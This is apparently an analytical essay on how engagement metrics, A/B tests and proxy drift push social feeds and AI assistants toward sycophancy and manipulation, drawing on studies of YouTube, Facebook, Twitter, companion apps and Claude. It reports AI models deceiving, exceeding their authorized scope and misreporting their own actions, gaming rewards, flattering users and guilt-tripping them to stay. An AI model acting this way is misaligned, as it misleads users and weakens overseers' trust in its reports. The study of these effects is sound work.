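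In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers evidence of usefulness. HH had done well on daily return. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

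A decision from September 2026 is better evidence of change. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it said it had used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress, not to block launches. Sixteen months later, it canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of behavior, although it had previously called the model state-of-the-art in areas such as software engineering and science. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported its own actions.

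OpenAI is therefore willing to hold back a capable model because of how it behaves. But neither evaluation measures flattery, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with another model that flattered users and was preferred by them. The decision was also OpenAI's alone. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the outcome but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such decisions.

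### Why choosing winners is a form of optimization

OpenAI both trained HH partly on user ratings and chose it partly because users liked it, so it is hard to say how much each step contributed. But choosing versions that users like can change an assistant even without training on ratings. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay, compares the process to evolution. Even if engineers changed an assistant at random, it would become better at retaining users as long as the company kept only the changes that raised retention.

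A simple case shows how the effect builds up. Suppose each proposed update changes retention by an amount X, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the company released every update, retention would on average stay the same. If it releases only those that raise retention, the average gain per proposal is

E[max(0, X)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Now suppose each update also changes how much the assistant flatters people, and this change correlates with the change in retention, with coefficient ρ. Selection then increases flattery by an average of 0.4ρ per proposal, measured in standard deviations of what one update does to flattery. If ρ is 0.3, a hundred proposals increase flattery by about 12 standard deviations, even if nobody trained the model to flatter or measured flattery. Chance would typically move the total by about 7 in either direction,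 so the increase would usually be visible.

Real tests are noisier than this, which would slow the process. Many updates also raise retention by making the assistant more useful, but the essay's concern is that there are easier ways to keep users than helping them more. An assistant could avoid correcting users, end its answers with suggestions for further questions, or say "I don't know" less often so that people don't try a competitor. A test that measures only retention can't distinguish these changes from real improvements.

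There is also reason to think the effect has been small so far. A test that ends in a decision to release or reject an update provides just one bit of information, whereas reinforcement learning gets feedback on every response. The essay therefore estimates that A/B tests had not yet played a major role in shaping models.

Counting bits can understate the effect, though. Picking the best of eight candidates yields three bits. More importantly, the number of bits limits how precisely a company can specify a behavior through testing, but not how much the behavior changes. OpenAI's engineers had already built several versions of GPT-4o, including a very flattering one, and the tests only had to favor that version.

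Companies also test much more than finished models. Meta compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in an A/B test, found that one gave 1.52% more breadth, and switched to it. The essay counts five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025 and 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the same month. Companies may not A/B test every change, but testing is becoming easier. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for running these experiments, and put its founder in charge of technology for OpenAI's applications.

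As with Chai's ranker, an auditor who looked only at the model could miss this kind of optimization. The evidence would be in the company's records of which versions it tested, which it rejected and how each one scored.

### What a week-long test misses

Some effects appear only after people have used a product for months. Google studied this with the ads on its search pages. More ads can bring in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore ads. In a week-long test, the company would see the extra revenue but little of the change in habits.

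Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running the same test for longer isn't enough. A long test mixes the new version's current effect with the effect of months of exposure on people's habits. The second effect is often much smaller, so a seasonal shift in the first can hide it.

Google's researchers used one method that separated users' immediate reactions to a version from the habits they formed while using it. They gave one group version A and another group version B for several months, then gave both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in behavior had to come from habits formed earlier. This method gives no results until the months are over.

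The second method gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, the researchers take a new random sample of people who normally get version A and show them version B for that day only. They compare these people with a group that has had version B all along. Since both groups see version B that day, a difference between them reflects their past experience.

Hohnhold and colleagues used the second method to follow ten changes to Google's advertising. In each case, people's willingness to click gradually moved toward a new level, along a curve that was roughly exponential:

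change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The constant τ sets how quickly people adapt. If τ were 60 days, only 11% of the final change would happen during a seven-day test, compared with 78% over three months, which was about the usual length of Google's long-term studies.

The results led Google to start considering long-term effects in 2011 when it ranked advertisements. They also led it to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was better for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported showing more advertisements instead.

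Few companies run experiments long enough for users' habits to settle. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) reports that many experiments run for days or weeks because of limited resources and pressure for quick results. Many firms call an experiment "long-run" once its result is statistically significant, even if people are still changing their behavior. A company with millions of users can reach significance within days, well before those users have formed new habits.

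People might enjoy an assistant's frequent praise in the first week and later stop believing it. Over time, they might also check its answers less, or bring it decisions they used to discuss with friends. A seven-day test could detect an immediate preference for a warmer tone, but it would reveal little about these slower changes.

Google's methods would need some adjustment for assistants. Monthly releases leave little time for a three-month study. Meta released three more versions in the three months after version 9, so it would have had to keep a group on an old version while everyone else moved on. Memory also makes it harder to compare users. Someone who has used version B for months has chat history and stored notes from that version, while someone who gets it for a day has them from version A. The two people would get different answers from the same model, so a difference in their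 behavior might not come from habits alone.

A longer test also helps only if harm eventually lowers the metric. At Google it did, because people who had seen too many bad ads clicked less. An assistant that made people dependent on it could instead increase daily use month after month. A long test that measured only return visits would then favor the harmful version more strongly than a short test would.

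### Long-running holdout groups

A company can withhold its changes from a small random group of users, called a holdout group, for months or years and compare that group with everyone else. The comparison measures the combined effect of many updates, including ones that looked harmless when tested separately.

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users, without telling them, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In 2022, the researchers recruited about 53,000 users in 13 countries from inside and outside this group. They used choices with real money at stake to find out how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month.

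People who saw no advertisements typically valued Facebook at $31.95, and people who saw them valued it at $31.04. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about $3 or more. But people who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that advertisements made the product noticeably worse for users, while the valuations showed no clear loss. With a holdout group, researchers can measure what people do and also ask them what the product is worth to them.

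An assistant company could do something similar by leaving a small group of users on an older model. If the group were the same share of users as Facebook's holdout, a service with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, would have 2.5 million people in it. But keeping an old model running costs money, and the people using it would miss improvements in accuracy and safety. The company would struggle to justify leaving someone for a year on a model that handles medical emergencies badly.

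A narrower holdout would avoid much of this. The company could give everyone the latest model and its safety fixes, but withhold from a small group any changes to the system prompt, suggested questions or notifications that it adopted because they raised engagement. To cover changes in the model's weights, the company would also have to train a second version without the engagement rewards, like Han and colleagues' baseline at Meta, and keep some users on it for months.

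## Proxy metrics and how they drift from what users value

A long experiment can show that a product has moved away from what its users want, but not why its metric stopped tracking their interests. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### How a proxy fails

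Some proxies are only weakly correlated with the goal from the start. YouTube once ranked videos by clicks, but people click before they have seen the video, so a click is weak evidence that they value it. Another message to an assistant is similarly weak evidence that its answer was good. If a proxy and real value are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, an item that scores z standard deviations above average on the proxy will, on average, be ρ × z standard deviations above average in real value. The top post out of 1,000 will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the proxy. With ρ = 0.3, its real value will be about one standard deviation above average. That is less than a third of the gain users would get if the proxy were perfect, but it is still better than a random post, and better data can raise ρ.

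That calculation assumes that the correlation holds for extreme scores, which are the ones a ranker selects. Among ordinary Facebook posts, more comments may well mean more interest. But Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in 2018 about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things white people are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Similarly, training Meta's assistant to get more hearts led it to say goodbye in conversations that nobody was ending. Once the correlation fails, further optimization can make things worse, so it helps to cap the score or limit how far training can move the policy.

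People and models can also learn to game a proxy. Facebook used to give a one-character comment 15 times the weight of a like, and people posted comments such as "." to push posts up the feed, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Cursor's coding agent learned to ask questions when an edit might have reduced its reward. Engineers can close loopholes like these once they notice them.

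Finally, users may change. Facebook found that more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. With an assistant, the change could go the other way. Someone who often hears from an assistant that they are right may come to trust it more and rate its next agreement even higher. Experiments on sycophancy support the increase in trust, but they cover single conversations, and only a study lasting months could test the effect on later ratings.

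### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

In 2012, YouTube stopped relying mainly on clicks to choose suggested videos and switched to time watched. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, the post announcing the switch, compares the old method to recommending a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. In a later post, YouTube conceded that the old system had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, such as those with cleavage in their thumbnails.

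YouTube's 2021 history of its recommendations reports that views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. YouTube accepted a large drop in its old measure of success, but the change also suited its business. The 2012 post noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day and said that more viewing would bring more revenue.

Ranking videos by watch time fixed the problem of videos that people opened and abandoned, but creators began adapting to it within months. Some shortened their videos so viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that neither change would necessarily work, because it was optimizing the length of the whole viewing session, including the videos people watched next.

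But viewers may regret a long session. The 2021 history gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer surveys, YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings, and it holds back some survey answers to check the predictions.

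YouTube doesn't say exactly how it combines the two predictions, but a simple version would multiply them. A video with 20 expected minutes of viewing and a 30% chance of a high rating would score 6. One with 10 expected minutes and an 80% chance would score 8 and rank higher, although people would watch it for half as long.

YouTube itself points out that surveys are limited because viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it added scores from human evaluators, who follow published guidelines, and trained a model to extend their judgments to other videos. In 2019 it started demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the US, watch time on these videos from recommendations outside people's subscriptions fell by 70%. That figure measures exposure, and YouTube doesn't report whether people's beliefs became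 more accurate.

The newer measures did not fully replace the older ones. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that click-through rate and watch time remained important in YouTube's system, alongside surveys.

### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Facebook responded by building a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN story based on documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, told the public in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favor posts that people wanted to discuss with friends and family, and would show less from publishers. He also promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

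At launch, Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, and an RSVP to an event 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, usually one with at least five different words, earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points, so an argument among strangers could count for more than many likes from friends.

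Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much this would increase posting. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each interaction kept people posting, which may differ from how much it meant to them. A researcher quoted by Metz noted that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

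By Facebook's own measures, the change increased interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed during 2018. But it reduced daily use on Android phones in India. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

Meanwhile, Facebook's researchers found that the metric rewarded hostility. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same pattern held across 13 other publishers and domains. In April 2019, another note described complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties have an incentive to blame Facebook for their negative campaigns, so this estimate is weaker evidence than the BuzzFeed analysis, which used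 Facebook's data.

The reaction emojis took longest to correct. Merrill and Oremus give the weights, with a like worth 1 throughout:

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once encouraged people to use the angry reaction on posts they disliked, although this caused the ranking system to show similar posts more often. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lowering the angry reaction's weight in the ranking that year, but the company backed out at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another.

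The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that news coverage of the angry emoji left out the love emoji, which had the same weight and which people used about 25 times as often. The objection is fair for the feed as a whole, since at five points each, a week's angry reactions would come to about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion for love. But Facebook ranked posts one at a time, and angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts, so the weight could still push a piece of health misinformation to the top even if it barely affected the average post.

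Facebook had kept the weight for three years, partly to protect engagement. When it set the weight to zero, people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall.

Other corrections were harder. Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by halving their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion and could still rank first after being halved. When Facebook cut the weight on reshares in 2020, it kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this gave publishers even more reason to post divisive material, since arguments attract comments, but the leaked documents don't cover what happened next.

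### Sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that assistants can have a gap between what users approve of and what benefits them. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

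In an example reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave trash hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The 51% figure needs care because Cheng and colleagues selected posts with a guilty verdict, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design and any disagreement counted against the models. According to an earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models also had to answer these posts with a bare verdict, which isn't how people normally get advice. On general advice questions, the models wrote full replies and still endorsed people's actions far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. But this comparison leaves out neutral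 and implicit answers, and the median model gave clear answers to only 885 of 3,027 questions. The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the results may not apply to newer assistants.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such advice affects people, with about 800 participants each. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. The second largely repeated the first, but told some participants that the reply came from a human. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

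The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, human or AI label | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
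| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgment, so labels probably wouldn't solve the problem.

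The experiments compared a chatbot that always approves with one that always disapproves, and the lack of a neutral version makes the results harder to interpret. Some of the difference in willingness to apologize may come from the critical chatbot making people feel guiltier, and some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking a chatbot that called them immoral. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, no one outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so the results show that the chatbot changed people's view of their own conflict, but not that the new view was less accurate.

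Even so, a company would learn from such ratings that users prefer the supportive chatbot. Based on the published margin of error, the 0.46-point difference in quality ratings is about a third of a standard deviation. If one user of each chatbot were chosen at random, the supportive chatbot would get the higher rating about 59% of the time. This advantage is modest, but a reward model trained on enough ratings would pick it up, and so would a large A/B test. OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025 showed that such a preference can help a flattering model reach the public.

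### Emotional appeals at goodbye

On companion apps, the gap between engagement and what users value appears when people try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two coders checked whether the chatbot's reply tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye.

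The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It was zero on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects what each app is designed to do. That is plausible, but the audit can't show whether anyone designed or trained the chatbots to behave this way. On several of the apps, users create the characters, and a language model can learn clingy farewells from fiction. Chai's low rate also suggests that the explanation isn't simple, because Chai had published research on ranking responses by whether users would continue the conversation.

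De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the messages work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The bot answered with a polite farewell or one of five appeals, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Says it wants to tell the user one more thing | 98 | 3.60 |
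| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got a polite farewell sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective appeal kept people chatting for about 82 more seconds. That is little time to lose in one evening, though it could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night.

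Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after an appeal to stay, and in about 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. A company that counted messages would have recorded each of those refusals as further engagement.

### Which way an assistant drifts

If a company rewards conversation length, an easy way to raise the score is to make leaving harder. Rewarding hearts pushed Meta's assistant toward closing conversations. In the advice experiments, responses that agreed with the user got higher quality ratings, and agreement can happen in a short conversation or a long one. An investigator who looked only for chatbots that keep people talking would miss these other two problems. To anticipate how an assistant will drift, a company could look for the easiest way to raise its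 chosen metric.

Using several metrics helps only if they disagree when something goes wrong. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the emotional appeals also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticize it to others. A company that tracked both message counts and long-term retention might notice the problem, at least for needy or coercive appeals, which drew the strongest reactions. An appeal that promises one more thing to say is harder to detect, because it kept people longest and only 4% of those who continued after it reacted negatively.

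Quality ratings, trust and intention to return all rose with sycophantic advice, so a company that combined these usual measures would have found no warning sign. Willingness to apologize and make amends fell, but assistant companies don't normally track that.

### Can better proxies solve the problem?

Some evidence supports the objection that feed companies simply chose bad metrics and that assistant companies can choose better ones. Using watch time as a metric reduced clickbait, and surveys gave YouTube information that watch time lacked. Some improvements didn't reduce engagement. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting angry reactions, and YouTube reports that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos.

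Cooper and Arnao argue that better designs already exist and that weak competition has kept platforms from adopting them. One ranks posts by users' predicted answers to survey questions, such as whether a post led to a bad experience. Another, called bridging, favors posts that people from opposing groups approve of. Social media platforms have used bridging mainly to choose the notes that add context to posts, not to rank their main feeds.

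A company may also back away from a better metric when it conflicts with an older one. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker version, as Narayanan recounts.

Surveying users immediately after a conversation with an assistant wouldn't necessarily help. Cheng and colleagues' participants were in effect answering such a survey, and they rated the sycophantic replies higher. Users might answer differently later, after they have seen how the advice turned out, but they may never learn that an apology would have saved a friendship. The survey would also leave out the friend, who is harmed too.

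Narayanan describes a similar blind spot in feeds. If a platform damages public debate, it affects people in both halves of an A/B test, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the harm. A better measure of each user's satisfaction can't fix this, because the harm doesn't fall only on the users whose feed changed.

Unlike feed companies, assistant companies can give a new model descriptions of thousands of conflicts before release and count how often it endorses conduct that most people would condemn. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require such audits. The test would have to vary and include people who were in the right. Otherwise, a developer could pass it by training a model to find fault with everyone, and users who had done nothing wrong would get worse advice.

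## Measuring regret and considered satisfaction

An audit can show how an assistant behaves, but not whether people are later glad they used it. To learn that, a company has to separate what users do in the moment from what they want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want the host to refill it or to take it away, and the host can't tell which by watching the guest eat.

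### Two selves in one user

In Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self and watches a series of videos. After each video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user watches the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough. After each video it still wants more with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) videos. Each video also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Once the reflective self has had enough, it gains nothing from further videos but still loses W on each one. The expected length of a visit, T, and its expected net benefit, S, are

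T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the reflective self wants and the second covers the extra ones. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, so if S would be negative, the user stays away and both T and S are zero.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Chance of still wanting more (q) | Videos per visit (T) | Net benefit (S) |
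|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 0.9, visits nearly double in length while the benefit falls by 90%. If the content becomes slightly more moreish, the user quits. A company that tracked only the length of visits would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. It also couldn't distinguish the 19-video visit, which is almost worthless to the user, from the 20-video visit, in which the user wants every video.

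Visits can also grow longer because users need more time to get what they came for. If q rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while v falls from 2 to 1.3, visits double to 20 videos but the benefit falls from 10 to 6, even with no impulsive viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant that spread a simple answer over several exchanges would have the same effect.

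To estimate moreishness, a company can ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with its logs. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against trying to minimize unwanted use, which would be zero if nobody opened the app. Some moreish content is also more valuable. Suppose the value of each video rose with its moreishness, so that v was 2 + p, and q stayed at 0.9. The benefit would then peak at about 14.7, when people watched roughly two videos too many. Removing all moreishness would eliminate those two videos but reduce the benefit to 10.

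The model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the user's real interests and that people can predict how much they will benefit from a visit. Neither assumption is safe for an assistant that changes what people believe.

### How feed companies measure considered preferences

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms and several research institutions. The paper combines public evidence with participants' reports about their own companies. Outsiders can't check those reports.

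Five of the seven platforms were already surveying users about single posts, typically by asking a random sample questions such as whether a post was worth their time. Like YouTube, several platforms have built models that predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Predictions this weak are unreliable for any one post but could still improve a feed on average.

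Survey answers also depend on the wording. People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered five choices, four of them positive, that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change to the ranking.

Broader surveys ask about satisfaction or well-being as a whole. Changes to a feed typically move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A company would need about 6,300 answers from each group to reliably detect even a difference of 0.05. One platform found that narrow goals worked better, since it could reduce how often strangers made unwanted contact with teenagers but could hardly raise general well-being.

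Users can also state a preference through controls such as "show me less", but on most platforms only a few percent do. Low use doesn't prove that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The few negative signals people give can be useful. When Facebook used them to predict which posts people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

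In a deactivation experiment, researchers get some people to stop using a platform and compare them with people who keep using it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These experiments test the whole product, so engineers can't use them to identify which part of the ranking to change.

### What these signals did to retention

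A company has a business reason to use better signals if they bring people back. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some quality scores, mainly ones that demoted clickbait and pages built to show advertisements, from a random group's feeds. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. In both cases, a company that ran only short tests would have wrongly concluded that demoting such content reduces use.

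The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but other survey questions did not. Cunningham and colleagues say in their abstract that surveys can increase retention, but they know of no clear public evidence for this. As with heart reactions on Meta's assistant, a correlation with retention may not be causal.

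### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

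Users preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the newest ones by 0.18. Ranking had a much larger effect on behavior. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people whom Twitter had long kept on a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. The comparison tweets came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference.

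Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. From each person's roughly twenty tweets, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

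The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so a real feed might do better. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Still, the result suggests that what people want on reflection can be partisan too. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel may want to hear that the other person was wrong, even after thinking it over.

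### Regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

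Claude's responses had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. These rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

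Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Most who acted on such beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, expressed no regret and continued to hold them.

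Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. A person who regretted a message a week later would have had little reason to reopen the chat.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a thumbs-up much less often, but the researchers identified many of those by users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

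These ratings don't prove that users preferred the riskier responses, since nobody knows how they would have rated the alternatives. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. For each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, the model chose among up to 32 responses. Its choices were disempowering about as often as responses picked at random, so using it neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

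### Wanting an AI companion and liking it

Regret is one sign that people's behavior no longer reflects what benefits them. Another is wanting something more while enjoying it less, a pattern psychologists have studied in addiction. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in a randomized trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

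The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The warmer versions expressed emotions, shared invented experiences and showed personal interest in the user. The colder ones were formal and avoided personal connection.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A company that collected ratings only after first conversations would have overestimated how much people liked warmth.

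Meanwhile, participants grew more attached, with their sadness at the end of conversations rising by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. People who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking future AI companionship. Yet a month of warm conversations made no detectable difference to emotional health compared with cold ones. The margin of error was 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a sizeable benefit over that month is unlikely.

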